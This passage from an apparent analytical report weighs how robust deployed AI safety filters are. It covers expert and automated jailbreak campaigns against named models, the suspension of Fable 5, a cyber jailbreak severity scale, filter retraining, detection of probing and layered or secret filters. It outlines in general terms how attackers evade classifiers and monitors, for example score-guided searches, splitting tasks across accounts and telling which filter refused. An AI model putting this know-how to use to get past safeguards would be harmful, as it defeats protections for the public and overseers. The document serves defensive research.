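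The factor of 40 comes from only two systems, and the expert did different work on each. The expert spent ten minutes finding and exploiting a publicly known weakness in the first, but had to develop a new technique for the second. A company can therefore gain a lot of time just by closing known gaps, but its next improvement may not bring another factor of 40.

Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, reports that the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to bypass, while those from others take about five hours. AISI also found that non-biological requests get past the safeguards much more easily than biological ones, even on the same model. More capable models were not reliably harder to bypass. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R²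 = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends most on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Later results on cybersecurity do not continue the trend. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks where the model acts on its own over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

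OpenAI put far more work into its next release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that the cyber safeguards of the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal bypasses. It worries less about bypasses that work for only one task, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the work would grow quickly for an attacker who needed a new bypass for each exchange.

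AISI nevertheless found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's account of the system card in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. The bypasses kept working through long tasks and didn't seem to reduce the model's performance much on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took measures against them before release. That makes those attacks less useful, but it doesn't tell us how long the released version would hold up against a new attempt.

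| Target | Field | Expert time to a universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a known weakness |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | Cybersecurity | Within hours in some cases |

In all of these cases, people attacked the complete system, filters included, and could adjust their methods as they went. Companies have defended biology more heavily and for longer than cyber, so the cyber figures don't show a decline from the biology figures. Overall, the best-defended systems of 2025 and 2026 took an expert about a working day to bypass. That is a large obstacle for a curious user but a small one for a group with a budget, especially since the group has to do the work only once.

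In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that defeated the deployed classifiers of two companies. The attack's only feedback was whether each attempt had been flagged, and it triggered many flags in the process.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards for Fable 5 in the month before it released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards almost at once. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

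After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners. The order barred access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, 22 days after its release and 19 days after its suspension.

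Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed very little. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic says that the work was routine defensive security and that Fable 5's filter blocked it only because the filter has a wide safety margin.

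The comparison is relevant because an attacker gains nothing from a difficult bypass if another model gives the same answer more easily. But its value depends on how Anthropic ran it, since a model finds a known flaw more easily when somebody points it to the right code. The comparison also covers only the outputs the Amazon researchers happened to extract. Even if those were harmless, the same technique might have produced something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber capabilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product while trying to get it back on the market.

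Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the reported behaviour. It says this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extremely strong.

The 99% figure is for a technique that Anthropic already knew and had trained the classifier to catch, so a high rate was to be expected. The figure can't be used to predict how well the classifier will do against a technique developed to get around it. Carlini and colleagues' warning about tests without adaptive attacks applies here too.

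The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much performance drops when Fable 5's safeguards hand work to a weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The success rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may be due to the tasks, since those that trigger a cyber or biology filter may be harder than the rest.

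### A scale for comparing bypasses

The government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

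Anthropic bases the level on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works for a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
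- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A published technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder kept confidential, gets zero.

The scores add up to a provisional level, except that zero capability gain ends the calculation at CJS-0. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example because the gap will take a long time to close.

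No official scores exist for the bypasses described so far, but the published accounts allow a rough comparison of three of them.

| Bypass | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, of Fable 5 | Little or none in Anthropic's tests | Several flaws, one demonstration of an exploit | Not public | Found within three days of release |
| AISI's, of GPT-5.5 | Potentially whatever GPT-5.5 adds to existing tools | Every malicious cyber request in the test | Probably high, since it worked in multi-step tasks | Six hours for experts |
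| AISI's, of GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently little loss of hacking performance | Universal | Probably high, for the same reason | Within hours for experts in some cases |

AISI's bypasses look more serious than Amazon's on at least the first two axes. But OpenAI responded to the GPT-5.5 bypass with updates, while Amazon's finding led to all users losing access to two models. If Anthropic's tests are right, that finding might not even have reached CJS-1. This mismatch between severity and response is a good argument for having a scale, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in designing one on which its own incident would score low.

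Of these axes, AISI's hours mainly measure discoverability, and only for the first person to find the technique. Once someone publishes it, its discoverability score rises to the maximum, however long the search took. Capability gain depends on what the model can do, so a bypass that took seven hours to find could be far less dangerous than one found in ten minutes on a stronger model.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to the flaw at that time would have been serious, because no other tool was known to find it. The same bypass would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Capability gain is a sensible measure of the additional harm from one bypass. But if it were the standard for the whole industry, each company could point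 to its competitors' models to show that its own bypasses add little, and the least protected of the capable models would set the level for everyone.

The scale covers only cybersecurity, but breadth is just as useful for describing the bounty programme on Anthropic's prototype. The best report contained fully detailed answers to five of the ten questions, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports. Half of the answers may be of little use to someone who needs every step of a process, whereas a single working exploit can be enough in hacking.

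### An automated campaign without human experts

AISI's results depend on skilled people. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested how well an automated attack works without them. Franco, who heads the security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), ran a program that used an openly available language model without refusal training to attack Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and later Fable 5.1. The program had access to them only through the ordinary programming interface. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child safety.

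An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judges, each a language model from a different company, rated the answer as genuinely harmful. The table gives the success rates for three types of attack, followed by how often the model replied at all.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that reacts to the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One rewritten request, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
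| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Attempts that got any reply (first two types) | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of the search among attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Fixed templates almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts per model. Search with feedback had a success rate about 50 times as high against Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as high against Fable 5. Only this search was adaptive, and it adapted to whatever the service returned rather than targeting the filter specifically. The near-zero rates for templates therefore show that Anthropic has closed old gaps, but they show very little about new ones.

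It is unclear how much, if at all, the campaign tested Anthropic's filters. Franco says that he did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, and that these would lower the success rates further. But Fable 5 comes with its classifiers attached, so they may have blocked some of the 44% of attempts that got no reply from it. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, where the search succeeded on 11.4% of requests against Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% against Fable 5. Blocks could explain that difference, but so could trained refusals. Cybersecurity made up only about 9% of the requests, so blocks on that subject alone can't account for all the missing replies.

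Among the attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded at almost the same rate against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5 therefore did better under this attack mostly because it answered less often. Not answering still protects an operator, but it makes the model less useful when some of the unanswered requests are harmless.

Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. But the search failed more than nine times out of ten for any one request, and Franco doesn't report a technique that worked across a whole field. The judges decided whether an answer was harmful, not how much it added to what a search engine would provide, so many of the successes might score low on capability gain. No one has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the answers it was given as harmful, and the most lenient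 confirmed 66.5%. When all five judges had to agree, the combined success rate of the first two types of attack on Fable 5 dropped from 2.7% to 0.8%.

None of this contradicts AISI's finding of a universal bypass in every system. Experts who spend hours on one technique can get much further than a program that briefly tries each of thousands of requests. Franco's search made only a few rounds of changes per request, compared with 200 in Lee and colleagues' attack on downloadable guard models.

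Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against both types of attack Franco tried, a search and a single rewritten request, and much worse against the rewritten request. The size of the difference is uncertain because he had switched to a newer attacking model by then. His paper is also inconsistent about the search. He writes in one passage that the gap disappears once missing replies are excluded, but his results still show success rates of 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 did improve on child-safety requests, where the search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

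## Updating the filter and watching for probing

Companies can update the filter whenever they learn of a bypass, and look at many requests together for signs of probing. A universal bypass is much less useful to an attacker if it stops working two days after someone finds it, and the attacker may never find one if the company notices the search and closes the account first. Neither measure needs secret rules, so a private filter is only worth having if it adds something to them.

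### The update cycle

An update starts when the company learns of a bypass from a user's report, its own testers or a review of stored conversations. One example is not enough to train on, so a language model writes many variants that apply the same technique to other harmful requests. The company retrains the filter on these variants together with ordinary harmless requests. Before deploying the new version, the company checks whether it blocks more harmless requests than the old one.

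The idea of learning from a few examples in this way comes from *Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). They started with one successful example of each of six known kinds of attack and had a language model attempt 1,000 variants per kind. They then retrained a guard model, Llama Guard 2, and reset its threshold to keep its overall refusal rate the same. The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. For altered versions of those attacks, which the guard model had never seen, it fell by 93.6%.

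Most of the improvement depended on the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the original examples, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variants. They also had a language model write text-matching rules instead of retraining the guard. The rules worked well on attacks that resembled the examples but much less well on altered versions.

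All of this assumes the company can recognise a successful bypass after the answer has gone out. In the experiment, another language model did this. On a real service, a bypass that nobody notices won't be used to update the filter.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed to start the cycle without waiting for a report. The filter is a small language model trained on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. It measures each new prompt's distance from the centre of each group, allowing for how widely the known prompts are spread. If a prompt is far from both centres, the filter treats it as a possible new attack and trains on it.

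In tests with ten known types of attack, the filter recognised about 95% of the attack prompts as unfamiliar. It needed a median of two updates, each based on a single prompt, to reach its best block rate against a type, though the slowest type took 38. Afterwards it still had an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts. (F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct.)

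Those two updates are quick partly because every prompt used for them was a real attack. On a live service, the prompts collected for updates would also include unusual harmless ones. The precision Yang and colleagues report implies that the filter wrongly treated about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts (3.5%) as unfamiliar. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, it would pick out about 95 of them along with roughly 340 ordinary requests. Someone would have to separate the attacks from the ordinary requests before training, or the filter would learn to block harmless requests. The test also did not include an attacker who adapted to the filter.

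### What retraining can miss

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) retrained Shieldstral, a small downloadable guard model, against one family of attacks. The training taught it to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. For a text *c* with parts *s*, the target score was max(*f*₀(*c*), maxₛ *f*₀(*s*)), where *f*₀ is the original guard's score.

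Before retraining, 75.0% of attacks got past the guard. Afterwards, 0.8% did in one training run and 1.6% in another, on test variants that Kanwat had kept out of training. These figures count only harmful requests that the guard flagged when undisguised. The guard flagged only 47% of undisguised harmful requests before retraining, and retraining did not improve that.

After the training, Shieldstral flagged slightly fewer ordinary harmless prompts, and its false positive rate on harmless text that resembled the attack rose only from 0.2% to 0.7%. The same training cut Llama Guard 3's miss rate from 82.0% to 2.5% but raised its false positive rate on harmless lookalikes from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat does not know why. A company therefore can't assume that a repair that adds few false positives to one filter will add few to another.

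Adding a fixed list of suspicious patterns worked less well than retraining the guard. The list stopped every attack of the kinds used in training but missed 23.2% of the new variants. With the list in place, the guard also flagged 58.6% of harmless structured documents, such as forms and FAQs, compared with 5.0% for the retrained guard.

Kanwat then let attackers adapt to the retrained guard.

| Test of the retrained guard | Got past |
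|---|---|
| Ready-made variants kept out of training | 0.8–1.6% of attacks |
| All 654 forms on a prepared list, plus 30 random changes | 4 of 50 requests |
| Search guided by the guard's score, up to 300 tries per request | 47 of 50 requests |
| Search using the guard's weights | 20 of 20 requests |

The score-guided search beat the original guard on all 50 requests and the retrained guard on 47, so retraining stopped it on only three. In 34 of the 47 successes, the search used an arrangement of text that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attacks in the training data. For 26 of the 47, a search that added only harmless text, without the feature that defines this family of attacks, also succeeded. The guard therefore had weaknesses largely unrelated to the gap Kanwat was repairing.

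Commercial services normally hide their filters' scores and weights, which would make such a search harder. The results are still another reason not to rely on the 99% block rate of Fable 5's replacement classifier.

### How much harm gets through before a repair

A company can roughly estimate its service's exposure by multiplying three numbers: the bypasses that attackers find per month, the days until the company repairs each one, and the harmful uses of each bypass per day. Suppose attackers find four bypasses a month, each works for ten days, and people use each one 50 times a day. That makes 4 × 10 × 50 = 2,000 harmful uses a month.

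| Days until repair | Harmful uses per month | Average number of working bypasses | Share of time with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.33 | 74% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.13 | 12% |

(The last column assumes that bypasses turn up at random times in a 30-day month. If the average number working at once is *m*, the share is 1 − e⁻ᵐ.)

The count of days starts when an attacker first uses the bypass, which may be long before the company hears of it. If eight of the ten days pass before anyone at the company notices, doubling the speed of the repair saves one day, while halving the time to notice saves four.

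How often a bypass is used also changes over time. It might be used five times a day while one person keeps it secret, then 500 times on the day someone posts it online. A company that reacts within hours of publication prevents most of the uses but almost none of the earlier, secret ones, which may include the most serious.

Peng and colleagues argue that rapid repair suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges. If OpenAI is right that serious cyberattacks take many exchanges, a repair might arrive in time to interrupt an attack. But if a single answer can do great harm, the first successful bypass matters more than the monthly total.

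Each repair can make a filter block more harmless requests, and these increases add up. If each one raised the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, four repairs a month would add 2.4 points in a year. All five methods that Peng and colleagues tried increased refusals of harmless requests at least slightly. A company that updates its filter often therefore also has to spend time reducing false positives, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's biology filter.

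### Why a search stands out

If a filter blocks 2% of harmless requests and 99.9% of an attacker's attempts, then after 1,000 requests each, an ordinary customer will have had about 20 blocks and a program searching for a bypass about 999. A single block could be a false positive, but the totals leave little doubt about which account is probing. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking attack triggered many flags in this way.

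A rate limit can use the same difference. If the company allows each account 50 blocked requests a day, an ordinary customer will probably never notice the limit, but a search that needs 3,000 attempts will take two months. Counting blocked requests works better than measuring the share of requests blocked, because an attacker can lower the share by adding harmless requests.

Many similar queries can also be a sign of probing, even if the filter hasn't blocked any of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) developed this approach for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture sends thousands of slightly different versions and watches how the label changes. Each version may look innocent, but ordinary users rarely send so many near-copies.

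Their detector is "stateful", meaning it stores earlier queries. It converts each picture into 256 numbers, so similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. For every new picture, it finds the 50 most similar earlier pictures from the same account and computes the average distance to them. If that average is below a threshold, the detector flags the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger a flag.

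Chen and colleagues tried two standard attacks, and both always succeeded eventually. One needed about 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 flags on average, and the other needed 14,720 and triggered 288. Both rates are about one flag for every 51 queries, close to the fastest possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. If each flag closed an account, even the more efficient attack would use up almost 300 accounts for one mislabelled picture. They also suggest delaying the closure by a random number of queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it.

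They then disguised the queries by shifting, rotating or recolouring the pictures, and these attacks still triggered at least 100 flags on average. But Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, beat this detector and three others with better adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer detector. The 2023 attack reportedly beats it only by adding so much noise that the result is useless, but that claim comes from the detector's designers and needs an independent test.

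### From pictures to conversations

Text is harder to compare than pictures because two requests can have the same purpose and hardly a word in common. An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that look harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well guard models detect such split-up tasks, using the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.60 when it judged each question separately.

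Brown and colleagues then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A retrained Llama Guard 3, which is much smaller, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Even at 0.86, the detector ranks a harmless user as more suspicious than an attacker about one time in seven. False positives also rose sharply when the simulated attacker mixed in many harmless prompts.

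In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) keep a checklist for each user instead of a selection of prompts. Experts first list the components of known harmful projects, such as a phishing kit. After each session, the system ticks off any component that the model produced, and it never removes a tick. It flags the user once the ticks cover a large enough share of one project. Harmless sessions add no ticks, so a user can't hide harmful sessions among them.

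In tests on nine models, Isak and Dressman found that an attacker succeeded 18.7% of the time when asking for everything in one message and 37.4% when spreading the parts over separate sessions. A checklist that covers all of a user's sessions is a sensible response. But because its ticks never expire, a web developer who builds a login page in March and an email tool in October could gradually start to look like someone assembling a phishing kit.

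A correct flag can also come too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. They counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Their best designs separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, with an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks, but every set-up was poor at flagging those tasks in time.

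Offline monitoring detects attacks late by design, but the delay matters less for probing than for data theft. A nightly review can interrupt a search that takes a week to find a way past the filter, but nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent to a thief.

### What watching cannot see, and whom it harms

Account measures offer less protection when accounts are cheap. The more efficient image attack would use up 288 accounts, which would cost about $29 at ten cents each. If each account needed a new phone number or payment card worth five dollars, the total would be $1,440, which a criminal group could still afford. An attacker can also spread the attempts across enough accounts that none reaches a limit. Brown and colleagues assume that the company can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user, and Isak and Dressman explicitly exclude attackers who use several accounts.

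Companies can compare requests across accounts. If 300 new accounts each send ten versions of the same request, the batch stands out even though no single account does. But a school class with a shared assignment produces a similar pattern. Isak and Dressman suggest future work on grouping activity by internet address, though a whole university may share a few addresses.

Watching for probing also fails when attackers search for a bypass elsewhere, for example on a downloaded guard model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot catch attacks prepared entirely offline, and recommend combining it with a defence against attacks that transfer from other models.

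False accusations are a more common problem. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per picture, a customer who sends 3,000 unrelated pictures has about a 95% chance of at least one flag. That chance grows with each picture, just as a patient attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. A company that automatically suspends accounts after one flag will therefore suspend some of its busiest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch, and treats the trade-off with false positives as fundamental.

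Researchers who test filters are at particular risk of suspension, because their requests look just like an attacker's. A detector can correctly identify probing without revealing its purpose. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible cyber bypasses of Fable 5 through HackerOne, but they have to probe the filter before they have anything to submit. If a company suspends researchers for probing, fewer bypasses will reach the people who could fix them.

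All of these methods also require the company to keep records of what people ask. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models lets it connect requests sent weeks apart, but the records would never contain all of a search spread over three months at one time. Longer storage would reveal slower searches, but more medical, legal and personal questions could leak.

Smaller records reduce this burden. Chen and colleagues store 256 numbers per picture instead of the original 3,072, and Isak and Dressman's inventory needs only a tick for each component. The 30 prompts per user that Brown and colleagues keep also take up little space, but they may be the ones the user would least want anyone to read.

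### Access for verified users

A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A filter usually can't establish either from the text. A company can check both separately, give verified professionals a looser filter, and make the public one stricter.

In the earlier example of three thresholds, the strictest setting caught 97 of 100 harmful requests but also blocked 990 harmless ones. Suppose 700 of those harmless requests came from security professionals and biologists who could get verified access. The strict public filter would then block 290 harmless requests. That is not many more than the 198 blocked at the middle setting, which caught only 85 harmful requests.

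Verification would also help prevent false accusations, since researchers could register before they start testing. But students and independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them, which would leave them with the stricter public filter. Verified accounts are worth stealing, and a vetted employee can turn out to be dishonest, so the company still has to watch those accounts for misuse. An attacker can also keep opening cheap public accounts to probe the public filter, unless the company checks the identity of everyone who signs up.

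## What a private layer adds, and when secrecy counts as protection

A private layer costs money and loses the company some goodwill. How much protection it adds to updates, monitoring and identity checks depends on what the company withholds. Attackers can often get around a filter without seeing its weights, but hiding its verdicts leaves them with much less information to work from.

### What the company withholds and what the attacker loses

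Most companies already keep the details of their filters secret, including the weights, the training examples and the threshold. An attacker then can't run a copy of the filter or calculate which change to a request would lower its score. That rules out attacks like the one Lee and colleagues ran on downloadable guard models. But an attacker can still test requests on the live service, which Lowd and Meek proved is enough to get past some simple filters. Secrecy mainly forces the attacker to search for a bypass on the company's computers, where the company can count the attempts.

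A uniform refusal has the same wording and delay whichever safeguard blocked the request. Fable 5's refusals aren't uniform, because only a classifier's block triggers a switch to another model. An answer that stops halfway must have passed the input filter.

Making refusals uniform slows some responses. An input filter can block a request in a fraction of a second, while an output filter has nothing to check until the model starts writing. To hide this difference in timing, the company has to delay its quick refusals, so a few users wait some seconds longer. Cut-off answers are harder to disguise, because the company would have to make every user wait while it checked each answer in full before showing any of it.

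A company can also keep several filters and choose one at random for each request, but people can get around this by resending blocked requests. If a request gets past only one of three filters, someone who sends it four times has about an 80% chance of getting it through at least once. Running all three filters on every request would block it every time but take more computing. Random choice works better if each account keeps the same filter for, say, a week. A bypass that someone posts online then fails for two thirds of the people who copy it, and resending it that week doesn't help them.

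Replacing the filter every night limits how long a bypass lasts. If the new filter has none of the old one's gaps, a bypass that someone finds at a random time of day works for 12 hours on average. If a bypass has a 60% chance of surviving each change, the average is two days. A company that rotates through a small set of filters brings old gaps back, as in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated spam game.

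With delayed consequences, the private filter records its verdict but blocks nothing, and the company closes the account about two weeks later. An attacker who sent 1,000 variations learns only that at least one of them triggered something. That is little more than one bit of information, compared with up to 1,000 bits from immediate verdicts. Getting a separate verdict on each variation would require 1,000 accounts, so at five dollars each, one round of testing would cost $5,000 and take about two weeks. The drawback, as with any offline monitoring, is that the attacker receives every answer before the company acts.

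The company can also choose not to announce the layer. Attackers then prepare for the safeguards they know about, which gives the extra filter its best chance against their first attempts. But visible blocks make the filter hard to keep secret. An attacker who can get past every known safeguard on a test copy, but still gets refusals from the live service, will suspect another filter. A single refusal could have a different cause, such as a lower threshold, but thirty would be hard to explain without another filter. An unannounced layer therefore also needs to delay its verdicts or hide them from users.

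### How much a second filter helps

Suppose a public filter misses 1 harmful request in 100, and a private filter behind it misses 1 in 10 of the harmful requests it checks. The share that gets past both is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(public misses) × *P*(private misses | public misses).

The last term is the private filter's miss rate on requests that got past the public one. If the two filters err independently, this rate is still 10%, so 1 request in 1,000 gets through (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

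Attackers choose their requests, though, rather than sending a random selection. If they tune their requests on the public filter, and 60% of those that pass it also pass the private one, the share that passes both is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, or about 1 in 167. The private filter then cuts successful attacks by only 40%, rather than the 90% it seemed to.

Both figures assume that the attacker learns only whether a request got past both filters. If each refusal also reveals which filter blocked the request, and the attacker can work on one filter without undoing what worked on the other, getting past the public filter takes about 100 trials and getting past the private one takes about ten more. The expected total falls from 1,000 trials to about 110.

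An attacker with a copy of the public filter can do even better by running the first 100 trials on their own computer. The table compares the expected number of trials on the live service, the only trials the company can see.

| Situation | Expected live trials |
|---|---|
| Public filter only | 100 |
| Both filters, independent errors, identical refusals | 1,000 |
| Both filters, 60% overlap, identical refusals | 167 |
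| Both filters, independent errors, refusals show which filter blocked | about 110 |
| Both filters, independent errors, attacker has a copy of the public filter | 10 |
| Both filters, 60% overlap, attacker has a copy of the public filter | about 2 |

Almost all of the benefit depends on the filters making different errors and on the attacker being unable to tell their decisions apart. If either condition fails, the company gains little from the second filter.

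Filters that make different errors are hard to build, as the shared mistakes in Young's tests suggest. A private filter that reads the same text as the public one and learned from similar examples would probably have many of the same gaps. The company may do better by giving the private filter other evidence, such as the model's internal activations or the account's history.

The budget for a private filter could also be spent on other things, such as faster repairs. In the earlier example of repair times, fixing each bypass after three days instead of ten cut harmful uses by 70%. That is a larger reduction than the private filter achieves with 60% overlap, but a smaller one than it achieves with independent errors.

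### Tests of layered defences

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, and their partners built a chain of input filter, model and output filter from openly available models and tested it with an attack designed to defeat the layers in turn. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attackers could see which layer had blocked a failed attempt, and 33% of the time when they prepared it on one system and used it on another.

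McKenzie and colleagues recommend that companies give every refusal the same format and response time, so that attackers can't tell which component was responsible. They also recommend keeping filter models strictly separate from publicly available ones. The two recommendations depend on each other. Uniform refusals hide little from an attacker who can run the public filter at home, because if a request passes there but fails on the live service, another component must have blocked it.

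The difference between 71% and 33% doesn't measure what uniform refusals would achieve. In the 33% test, the attackers had prepared their attacks entirely on another system. Against a service with uniform refusals, they could still see whether each attempt had failed and adjust the next one, so they might do better. The tested filters also had the advantage of being allowed to block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could accept, but commercial filters probably use larger models and more training data.

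Following the advice on separate models could be expensive for a small company. The best filter in these tests was Gemma 2 with a few examples in its instructions. Gemma 2 is a general-purpose model that anyone can download, but it did better than the purpose-built guard models. A company that can't train its own filter may have to choose between a good public model and a weaker private one.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a defence that withholds its verdicts, though it addresses a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. The system rewrites such text as plain statements of fact, drops any commands and answers the user's question normally. Because it never sends a refusal, the person who planted the instructions gets no direct signal of whether they worked.

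Shkolnikov had another language model attack the system in 30 scenarios per type of attacker. The defence held in 87% of scenarios both against attackers who knew how it worked and had a rebuilt copy of it, and against attackers who saw only its answers. But Shkolnikov gave the second group a separate model that judged whether each attempt had worked, and they used its judgements to plan the next one. This restored the success signal that the design removes, so the test can't show how much removing that signal hinders an attacker.

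It offers a little more evidence on whether hiding a defence's workings helps. When attackers had a success signal, those who knew how the defence worked did no better than those who didn't. But with only 30 scenarios, the margin of error runs from 70% to 95%, so the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Prompt injection is also a more favourable case for secrecy, because the person who plants the instructions may never see the answer, while someone trying to bypass a safety filter always does.

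In Shkolnikov's system, a fixed program outside the model decides which actions to allow based only on where an instruction came from, not its wording. He found no way for untrusted text to authorise an action in any of the 8,729 possible configurations up to a certain size, and extended the result to larger ones with a short proof. A company can therefore publish a rule like that in full. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous, so safety filters rely on classifiers, which have gaps that a company might want to hide.

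### The dispute over secrecy

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the modern rule about what to keep secret to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, which changes and is held by few people, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

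Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which Levchenko was still teaching to computer security students in *Principles* (2017). Their principle of open design is that a defence should depend on secret keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a secret design. They argued that an open design lets many people review it without endangering the defence and lets sceptical users check it for themselves, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

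The last reason applies to guard models that anyone can download, but much less to a filter on a company's own servers, which may serve millions of users without any copies in circulation. The other two apply fully, since outsiders can't review a filter they don't know about.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that not everyone agreed, especially people used to military security. Some accepted that a defence shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance but still wanted to keep its design secret. They argued that secrecy could significantly increase the burden on attackers, "especially the risk of detection". A similar argument supports delayed consequences, because an attacker who doesn't know what triggers an account review risks the account with every request.

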